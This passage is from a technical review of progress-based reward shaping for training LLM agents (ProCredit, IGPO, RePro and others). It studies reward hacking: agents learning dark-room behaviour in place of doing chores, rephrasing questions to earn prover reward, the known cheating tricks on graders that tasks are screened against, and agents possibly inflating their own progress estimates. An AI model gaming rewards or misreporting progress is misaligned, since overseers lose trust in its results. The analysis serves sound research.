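Discounting had the largest effect of any setting. With γ = 0.95, ProCredit lost about 3, 10 and 13 points at the three model sizes.

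If an attempt succeeds on turn 20, its first turn gets 0.95¹⁹, or 38%, of the outcome reward. If it succeeds on turn 40, the first turn gets 14%. Every extra turn, wasted or necessary, lowers the credit of the turns before it. Ma and colleagues found that, with discounting, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in more than 90% of the groups where every attempt succeeded. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts without discounting, that share fell to between 5% and 16%.

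The agents learned to take fewer turns, even on tasks that needed more. At 9 billion parameters, the average length on hard tasks fell from 31.2 to 24.1 turns, and the success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%. Discounting lowered the result for GiGPO, another method that used the same progress rewards, from 74.4% to 57.0% at 35 billion parameters, but had no effect at 4 billion.

### Building tasks around a hidden correct answer

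ProCredit depends on whatever checks a task already has. Hu and colleagues instead build tasks so that progress is measurable throughout. A program first generates a complete and correct set of records, such as a shop's customers, products and transactions. It writes them to ordinary files, then damages the files, for example by duplicating rows or renaming categories, and logs the damage. The agent sees only the damaged files and has to produce a clean database.

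Because the program holds the correct records, it can determine what the result should be after every stage of the repair. In an accounting example, a fictitious company's cash is listed as 230, 239, 243 or 246 million dollars, depending on the document. The program planted the wrong figures itself, so it can identify 246 million as the correct answer and the rule in the instructions that leads to it.

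Each task has a list of stages with weights that add up to 1, and some stages have others as prerequisites. Writing w for a stage's weight, the potential is

Φ = sum over stages of w × (lowest score among the stage and all its prerequisites)

Each score runs from 0 to 1. If the sales table is 40% correct and the monthly totals calculated from it look perfect, the totals earn only 40% of their weight. If the agent later overwrites the correct part of the sales table, both the table and the totals lose credit.

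The reward for a whole attempt is 1 for submitting work that passes a strict final test, plus 0.25 times the final Φ, so a pass earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25. During training, each turn's reward is the change it made in Φ, and Hu and colleagues compare the turn's return with the average at the same turn number in other attempts at the task. In one group of eight attempts at the shop task, five ran out of room for text, two submitted incomplete work, and one finished everything but never submitted it, which earns 0.25.

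To see how much an outcome reward would miss, they examined 24 such groups, half from an untrained model and half from a trained one. None of the 192 attempts passed the final test, but Φ varied within every group.

The full collection has 1,170 tasks in areas such as data engineering, security and mathematics. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on it and tested the model on 18 long computing and mathematics tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. The share of attempts that fully solved a task rose from 12% to 16%. With five tries per task, the model solved five of the 18 tasks, up from three before training. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also solved five. On 18 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, the model's score rose from 4% to 10%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 52%.

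Those gains combine the effects of new tasks and a new reward. The comparison that separates these effects used a 9-billion-parameter model and the same 18 tasks. The average score includes credit for partial solutions.

| Reward in training | Average score | Solved in at least one of five tries | GPU-hours per training step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0.25 | 1 of 18 | – |
| Outcome only | 0.25 | 1 of 18 | 16.7 |
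| Outcome + Φ itself on every turn | 0.29 | 1 of 18 | 9.7 |
| Outcome + change in Φ, turns pooled | 0.28 | 1 of 18 | 10.9 |
| Outcome + change in Φ, compared by turn number | 0.29 | 2 of 18 | 9.0 |

Every reward based on Φ did better than the outcome alone, which produced no measurable improvement in this model. Training with Φ also used fewer resources, probably because the system had fewer uninformative groups to replace. The evidence that rewarding the *change* in Φ works better than rewarding Φ itself is weak, since the average scores are equal and the number of full solutions differs by one task. However, Hu and colleagues report that when Φ itself was the reward, attempts grew longer and more of them reached the length limit before submitting. This is to be expected when an agent is rewarded for staying in a good state.

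### Why both systems keep the final potential

If the final potential were set to zero, every attempt would have the same shaping total, and a group of failures would again have identical scores. Both systems therefore keep the final potential, which changes the objective so that partial completion earns reward in itself.

Ma and colleagues prove that a success always scores at least 1 point more than a failure at the same task. They also prove that if some policy can complete the task every time, the best policies are the same as before. They say AppWorld meets this condition because its tasks are deterministic and come with reference solutions.

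The proof is about perfect policies, though, and training compares imperfect ones. Suppose a cautious policy passes 10% of the time and leaves the work 90% complete when it fails. A bold one passes 20% of the time and leaves nothing usable when it fails. With the weight of 0.25 that Hu and colleagues use, the cautious policy averages

0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9 ≈ 0.33

and the bold one averages 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25. Training would favour the policy that succeeds half as often. Hu and colleagues show that this can happen only if the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. By the same formula, the limit for ProCredit's weight of 0.5 is about 33 points.

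They reply that they report success under the strict final test, where any such distortion would show. That's reasonable, and the model trained on outcomes alone did no better. But they used the weight of 0.25 in every run without tuning it, so their results don't show how much a different weight would raise or lower the success rate.

A small weight on progress also offers less protection than it seems to. When every attempt in a group fails, the only differences in reward come from progress, and GRPO divides them by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the progress rewards by ten also multiplies the standard deviation by ten, so the advantages stay the same. In the group with only A and B, comparing whole attempts would give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether c was 0.5 or 0.05.

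In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), agents working on simulated household chores had to predict what they would see next, and their reward included a small term for changes in the accuracy of those predictions. With the term weighted at 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, the agents ended training with success rates of 1% or less, because they had learned to make their surroundings predictable instead of doing the chores. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents did as well as those trained without the term.

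Ma et al. and Hu et al. both answer that their agents can't raise Φ by predicting well, because Φ comes from the state of the work. Their training runs didn't collapse, which supports this, but neither group tested a state-based measure that was somewhat wrong. Hu et al. also describe their per-turn credit as a return minus the group's average, without the division, so Hu et al.'s runs may not have been exposed to the full effect.

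### Unequal checks, detours and reading

Measuring progress as the fraction of checks passed gives every check equal weight. If nine checks test whether files exist and the tenth tests whether the program works, an agent can reach 90% without doing anything difficult. Yang, Shi and colleagues also note that passing 10 of 20 checks on a hard task may take far more work than passing 2 of 4 on an easy one, although both score 50%. They therefore use the number of checks passed instead of the fraction, and they built their tasks so that each check represents roughly the same amount of work, which they call an approximate principle. The choice between counts and fractions matters for them because they make one attempt per task and compare scores across tasks. It matters less in GRPO, which compares each attempt only with others at the same task.

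Hu and colleagues argue that their stages are better than the fraction of tests passed, which they say ignores whether the agent has undone earlier work. That is true of a fraction computed once at the end, but ProCredit's fraction falls as soon as a check breaks. Prerequisites still have an advantage, because they withhold credit for results that rest on faulty work. Neither paper reports an experiment comparing the two kinds of measure on the same tasks.

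Some good work has to break things first. Suppose an agent's code passes six of ten checks, and the agent decides to restructure it. The next turn leaves only two passing, and later turns bring the total to ten. Under ProCredit, the turn that broke the code loses 0.2, but its return is still

1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.2

because it includes everything that came afterwards. An agent that completes the restructuring therefore isn't worse off for the detour. The danger is in running out of turns halfway. The attempt would then score 0.1, while leaving the code alone would have scored 0.3, so an agent that often fails to finish such changes learns to avoid them. This follows from the formulas, and neither group tested it. The tasks of Hu and colleagues are unlikely to reveal the problem, because they accept a task only if Φ rises steadily along the reference solution.

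Reading and planning don't change any files, so they earn no reward of their own. The return partly solves this by crediting each turn with the progress made from then on. In the alarm example, reading the list therefore gets as much credit as setting the alarm. But a pointless turn in the same place would get that credit too. Training can separate useful reading from idling only by comparing many attempts, including some in which the agent read first and got further.

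Some evidence suggests that agents can learn when to look things up without a special reward for doing so. Yi and Song trained a small controller that tells a language model when to retrieve information, check its work, revise or submit, and rewarded it only for the quality of the final result. Quality rose by 18.2 percentage points on a set of customer-service tasks and by 10.0 points on coding. But the controller chose among only seven operations, which is much easier than learning what to read in a large codebase.

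These rewards also do not penalize extra turns. The model that Yang, Shi and colleagues trained used 94 turns per test task on average, up from 31 before reinforcement learning. On six tasks that it failed, it took between 164 and 473 turns before time ran out. In experiments with a smaller model, attempts kept getting longer as the agent tried to pass more checks.

### Gaming the checks, and tasks without any

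Hu and colleagues try 14 ways of cheating on every task before using it, including submitting empty output, copying the input and trying to find the grader's private files. Every attempt has to score zero on both Φ and the final test. The code that measures progress is separate from the code of the final test, so that a mistake in one doesn't carry over to the other. The cheating checks cover only known tricks, tried on the untouched starting files, so an agent that has honestly done half the work might find others.

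Yang, Shi and colleagues had a language model audit their tasks and reject those with leaked tests, shortcuts or checks too weak to establish that the agent had reached the goal. Ma and colleagues rely on progress requiring a real change in the environment. An agent therefore can't earn reward through words alone, but a change can satisfy a check and still do damage. Because ProCredit leaves out checks that already pass at the start, its measure of progress doesn't include conditions such as "the calendar is unchanged". If the alarm task had that condition, an agent that did what B did and also wiped the calendar would make the same progress as B, and the two would rank equally among failed attempts. The condition still counts towards success, so the problem affects only comparisons between failed attempts, but progress rewards were meant to improve those comparisons.

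Many tasks have few checks or none. The 15,000 terminal tasks that Yang, Shi and colleagues used had a median of four checks, and another collection they tried reported only pass or fail. Ma and colleagues note that their method falls back to comparing whole attempts when a task has only one or two checks, or when all the checks pass on the last turn, because there is then no progress within an attempt to credit. Hu and colleagues can generate a new task in about 30 seconds of computing time, but someone first has to design a program that supplies the right answer. They left out open-ended requests to improve something and tasks that depend on live services, because no such answer exists in advance.

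## Progress as a rising chance of success or a gain in information

A language-model agent may spend a long time reading code before changing any of it, and a measure based on its files shows no progress during that time. To reward such work directly, a designer can define the potential on the agent's *history*, the record of everything it has done and read so far. The shaping terms cancel as before. A history never repeats, but a turn that leaves its potential unchanged earns no shaping reward if there is no discounting.

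### The chance of success

One such potential is the agent's chance of completing the task from this point. Suppose a program crashes, the fault is equally likely to lie in any of five modules, and the agent can submit only one fix. Guessing now would give it a 0.2 chance of success. If it first searches the logs and finds that three of the modules never ran, two candidates remain and its chance rises to 0.5.

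| Turn | Chance of success afterwards | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.2 | – |
| Search the logs | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Repeat the search | 0.5 | 0 |
| Read one of the two remaining modules | 1 | 0.5 |
| Submit the fix | 1 | 0 |

The rewards add up to 0.8, the final chance of success minus the initial one. Reading one module is enough to locate the fault, because if it isn't there it must be in the other one. A reward for newly passed tests would have come entirely on the last turn.

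If turns are limited, the repeated search can lower the chance of success because it uses a turn that the agent needed for reading. Wu and colleagues describe a task small enough to solve exactly, in which an agent calls tools to identify a hidden target. The best action depends on the probabilities of the possible targets, the number of calls left and the remaining budget. They point out that a score based only on the latest result can leave out earlier evidence that changes an action's value.

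The chance of success also depends on who finishes the task. The table assumes an agent that would submit its best guess from wherever it stands. Suppose instead that the agent in training searches the logs first in half of its attempts, guesses at once in the other half, and always guesses after searching. Its chance at the start is then 0.35, the average of 0.5 and 0.2. Searching raises this by 0.15 and guessing at once lowers it by 0.15. These changes are the actions' *advantages*:

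A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

V(h) is the policy's chance of success from history h, and Q(h, a) is its chance after taking action a from there. The advantage of the action is Q(h, a) − V(h). When a model writes a line of reasoning, the next history is the old one plus that line, so the change in the chance of success is exactly the advantage. When the model runs a search, the change also depends on what the search returns, so it equals the advantage only on average.

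Once the agent has learned to search every time, its chance of success at the start is already 0.5, so searching earns a reward of 0. The search is as useful as before, but it no longer improves on what the agent usually does.

### Measuring progress under another policy

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to maths problems. They rewarded each step of a solution by how much it changed the chance of success, measured under a separate policy called the *prover*. Designers had usually scored each step by whether it was correct or by the chance of success after it.

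There was a mathematical reason not to calculate the added advantages from the policy being trained. The usual training algorithms already reinforce each action in proportion to its advantage under that policy, so adding the same advantages with weight α multiplies the update by 1 + α without changing its direction.

A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can solve the problem from almost anywhere. If the policy merely restates the question, the prover's chance is the same before and after, but it is also nearly the same after a good step. A very weak prover fails from everywhere. One way to get a prover in between is to let a policy make K attempts and keep the best one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability

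1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If a good step raises p from 0.05 to 0.15, the gain is 0.10 for a prover with one attempt, 0.29 with four attempts, 0.19 with 32 and about 0.001 with 128. Four attempts worked best in most of the experiments in which Setlur and colleagues used the scores to search for solutions.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a model to predict the prover's advantages and added its predictions to the outcome reward. With this combined reward, Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters reached over 7% higher accuracy than with the outcome reward alone, and learned about six times as fast. The best prover for both models was the 2-billion-parameter model as it was before reinforcement learning, so a weaker model can provide useful rewards for a stronger one.

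They also found that when they rewarded each step with a strong prover's chance of success, the trained policies only rephrased the question and never solved it. Rephrasing would have earned nothing if they had rewarded the change in that chance instead.

Over a whole solution, the prover's advantages add up to the outcome minus the prover's chance of success at the start, so rewarding their total would give the policy no new information. The method instead credits each step only with its own progress, not with the progress that follows. This loses the guarantee of potential-based shaping. A step that lowers the prover's chance now but raises it later gets too little credit, so the theory in *Rewarding Progress* requires a prover that doesn't rank steps too differently from the policy.

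### The price of an estimate

The direct way to estimate a chance of success is to attempt the rest of the task several times from the same point and count the successes. With eight attempts from just before the log search and eight from just after it, the estimated gain would typically be off by about 0.23, while the true gain is 0.3. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 160 attempts from each point. For an agent that uses tools, each attempt means more searches and more waiting.

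Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, cite earlier work in which such sampling needed 8 to 10 times as many samples. Their own method uses only final outcomes to learn a score for each of the agent's replies. They train a second language model alongside the agent and score each reply by the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under this model and its probability under a fixed copy. Training adjusts the second model until the scores in a conversation add up to a good prediction of the outcome. In tests with simulated users on maths tutoring, document writing and medical advice, agents trained on these scores did better than agents trained on the outcome alone.

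The scores drifted during training, even for a fixed set of conversations, so a reply could gain or lose reward although nothing about it had changed. To prevent this, one version of the method uses the scores only to divide the outcome reward among the replies. The shares always add up to the outcome, so extra replies can't raise the total. But no share can be negative, so a reply that undoes progress is never penalized, and in a conversation with an outcome of 0 every reply gets 0. This version therefore can't distinguish between failed attempts, although doing so is one of the main reasons for measuring progress.

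### Rewarding a gain in information

If the designer knows the correct answer to a question, there is a much cheaper measure. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, train search agents with a method called IGPO. After each turn, the software appends the correct answer to the history and calculates how probable the model finds it. The agent doesn't see this answer. The reward is

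r = log p(correct answer, after the turn) − log p(correct answer, before the turn)

where log p is the average over the answer's tokens. If a search raises the probability of a one-token answer from 0.2 to 0.5, it earns about 0.92, and repeating it earns nothing if the probability stays at 0.5. The logarithm gives a lot of weight to small probabilities. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 earns 2.30, although the agent would still almost always answer wrongly.

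Before training on these gains, the method subtracts the average gain in the group of attempts and divides by the standard deviation. It normalises the outcome rewards separately in the same way, then credits each turn with all the rewards from that turn onwards. Because the average is subtracted, a search that adds nothing gets a negative reward when the average gain is positive, which discourages repetition. It gets a positive reward when searches in the group mostly lowered the probability.

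Wang, Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions using up to ten turns of Google searches. The table gives their average F1 scores on seven sets of questions. F1 measures how much the words of the agent's answer overlap with those of the correct one, from 0 to 100.

| Reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
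| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The smaller model gained twice as much from the combination, probably because more of its groups contained no correct answer. The calculation lengthens training by less than 0.02%, because the software appends one copy of the answer for each turn and scores all the copies in a single pass.

Wang, Dai and colleagues argue that the second row shows the reward isn't open to reward hacking, since an unsound reward would have made training collapse. The row does show that these runs didn't collapse, but the gain still depends on the model's own probabilities, and there may be ways to raise them without evidence. For example, although they didn't observe this, an agent that lists ten possible answers in its reasoning might make each one more probable, including the correct one.

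An agent can also gain information and still answer wrongly. In *CIGPO* (2026), which uses a similar reward, the total gain per attempt across 3,972 attempts averaged 4.06 when the answer was correct and 2.10 when it was completely wrong. The difference is hard to interpret because, as *CIGPO* points out, the questions with higher gains may have been easier.

Later results with information gain are positive but vary widely. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards individual search queries and reports that a 3-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer to 43.0% of questions on average. This was 0.9 percentage points more than with GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state. Each training step took about 6.4% longer than with a method that rewards only whole attempts. *TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) measures the correct answer's probability under a separate teacher model.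 If the teacher stays fixed, the potential doesn't shift as the agent learns. The paper reports that its method improved exact matches by 11.8% and F1 by 13.6% over PPO with a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Asking questions without a known answer

Many tasks have no single correct answer to score. *InfoPO* (2026), on agents that work with users, therefore measures how much a reply from the user or a tool changes the agent's next action. The software hides the reply, recalculates the probability of that action and rewards the difference. This reward gets more weight when the outcomes in a group are too similar to learn from.

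The measure doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. A misleading reply that sends the agent to the wrong file can earn as much as a helpful one. The reward can't be negative on average, so later turns don't cancel it. In principle, an agent could earn reward by repeatedly asking the user to pick a number and acting on the reply, which would make this an activity reward, though the outcome reward works against this.

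A list of hypotheses gives a firmer basis for measuring progress. With 16 equally likely possibilities, a yes-or-no question that splits them in half yields one bit of information, and asking it again yields none. The total can't exceed four bits, however many questions the agent asks. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) rewards a question for its expected information gain and adds a reward for guessing correctly within three turns.

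*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) trains models to ask users clarifying questions. It rewards each piece of information that a question brings out, and adds an estimate of how well the conversation will end. The estimate takes little compute because the software samples possible continuations from a graph of conversations built in advance. A question that brings out nothing receives a small penalty. The reward per question is capped so that one very productive question doesn't dominate training, but the cap gives the model an incentive to split such a question in two, which the penalty for longer conversations has to outweigh.

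### Does reading count as progress?

Ma, Zhu and colleagues argue against information-gain rewards because they think the measure of progress should come from the environment, not from the policy's own predictions. Their ProCredit system reruns a task's acceptance checks after every turn and gives no reward for a query that leaves the environment unchanged. They object that information gain does reward such queries. This objection is a little too strong, because information gain rewards a query only if it makes the correct answer more probable.

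Their position makes sense for tasks such as changing alarms, editing a database or repairing a program, where success depends on the final state and the designer can check that state along the way. Many sequences of commands lead to the same state, so there is usually no single correct text to score. An agent doesn't need a separate reward for reading the list of alarms, because that turn gets credit for the changes that follow.

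Information gain is better suited to questions that the agent has to research. Searches don't change the outside world, and the only check is whether the final answer is correct, so ProCredit would have no progress to measure and would fall back on comparing whole attempts. Information gain can still identify the search that found the answer, even if the agent later gave a different answer.

Diagnosis falls between these cases because it involves both a search for information and a repair. In the five-module example, checks on the program would credit the log search only in attempts that went on to fix the fault, and would give equal credit to a pointless turn at the same point. Measuring information gain would distinguish the two turns immediately. Tests are better for judging the fix, so a designer could use information gain for the search and checks for the repair. ProCredit and IGPO were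 not compared on the same tasks, so the case for each rests on what it can measure.

### Letting the agent judge its own progress

Asking an agent to estimate its own progress requires neither checks nor a known answer. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, first tested whether such estimates help an agent on WebShop, a simulated online shop. When models were asked to estimate their progress before each action, DeepSeek's success rate fell from 57.4% to 53.5%, and GPT-5.1's from 42.8% to 36.3%. In one case, the model put its progress at 80% because it mistook an available colour for one it had selected.

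Success rates rose to 59.6% and 47.3% when the models first saw examples in which the same model had estimated progress after learning how each attempt ended. Some of this gain came from simply seeing examples, since examples with random progress figures gave 57.8% and 45.3%.

Their training method, RePro, builds on this result. The agent estimates its progress as it works. After the attempt, it reviews the whole record and the outcome and gives every step a revised estimate, pₜ, between 0 and 1. The step's progress reward is β(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ), where β is a weight. The agent also earns rewards for the outcome and for original estimates that agree with the revised ones. Before this training, it learns the format from examples that a larger model has annotated.

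The table shows success rates on 256 test tasks, averaged over the later part of training. ALFWorld consists of simulated household chores, and Sokoban is the box-pushing game. "Prompt" means the agent estimates its progress but receives no reward for it.

| Task and model size | Prompt | Prompt + format penalty | Estimate itself as reward | RePro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 67.2% | 63.2% | 70.5% | 76.1% |
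| WebShop, 3 billion | 68.2% | 71.7% | 70.9% | 79.7% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 74.7% | 75.6% | 70.6% | 80.5% |
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 78.5% | 88.1% | 65.6% | 96.0% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 91.4% | 97.8% | 96.6% | 97.5% |
| Sokoban, 4 billion | 74.1% | 79.2% | 80.1% | 81.6% |

RePro did best in five of the six settings. Using the estimate itself as the reward on every step was much less reliable, and on ALFWorld it lowered the smallest model's score by 13 points. In the last two rows, however, a simple penalty for badly formatted replies came within a few points of RePro or slightly beat it.

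The annotated examples also explain part of the improvement. On WebShop, Ma, Zheng and colleagues trained some agents on those examples and then on the outcome alone. RePro still led these agents by 4.7 to 6.6 points in a comparison of the best result from each run. For the 3-billion-parameter model, RePro led the prompt alone by 11.7 points, so more than half of that lead came from the examples.

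It is less clear that the estimates measure progress. RePro's estimates were on average 32 percentage points higher in successful attempts than in failed ones for the 3-billion-parameter model, and 19 points higher for the 7-billion one. Without RePro, the gap was about 1 point or less. But RePro's figures come from the review, when the agent already knows the outcome, so a gap would appear even if it couldn't recognise progress. In successful attempts by these two models, the estimates also rose almost in a straight line over time, a pattern an agent could produce by counting its steps.

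### When an agent can move its own score

The invariance theorem assumes that the policy can't change the potential. A potential based on the agent's own probabilities or judgements breaks this assumption, because training changes both the behaviour and the score. The clearest measured case is Wang's household agents, which learned to make their surroundings predictable instead of doing the chores. Their reward for better predictions could add at most 0.1 over a whole attempt, while success earned 10. Training collapsed in all eleven runs that kept both this kind of reward and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. The larger models had improved at first, so a short trial could have looked promising.

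IGPO also divides its gains by their standard deviation, but it didn't collapse, most likely because its agent predicts the correct answer to a question, which it can't change. An agent that predicts its next observation can make that observation predictable by staying where nothing happens. If an agent did find a way to inflate its gains under IGPO, dividing by the standard deviation would again cancel any reduction in their weight.

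RePro's only fixed target of this kind is the outcome. Training reinforces what the agent writes while acting but not the later review, so the agent isn't directly rewarded for generous marks. However, the review is based on what the agent wrote, and the same network produces both. The agent could therefore learn to describe its work in ways that raise the estimates, or to report steadily rising progress both while acting and in the review, which would earn the reward for agreement. Ma, Zheng and colleagues didn't report either behaviour, and the higher success rates suggest that neither dominated training. They also note that these tasks have no true measure of progress to check the estimates against, which would make modest inflation hard to detect.
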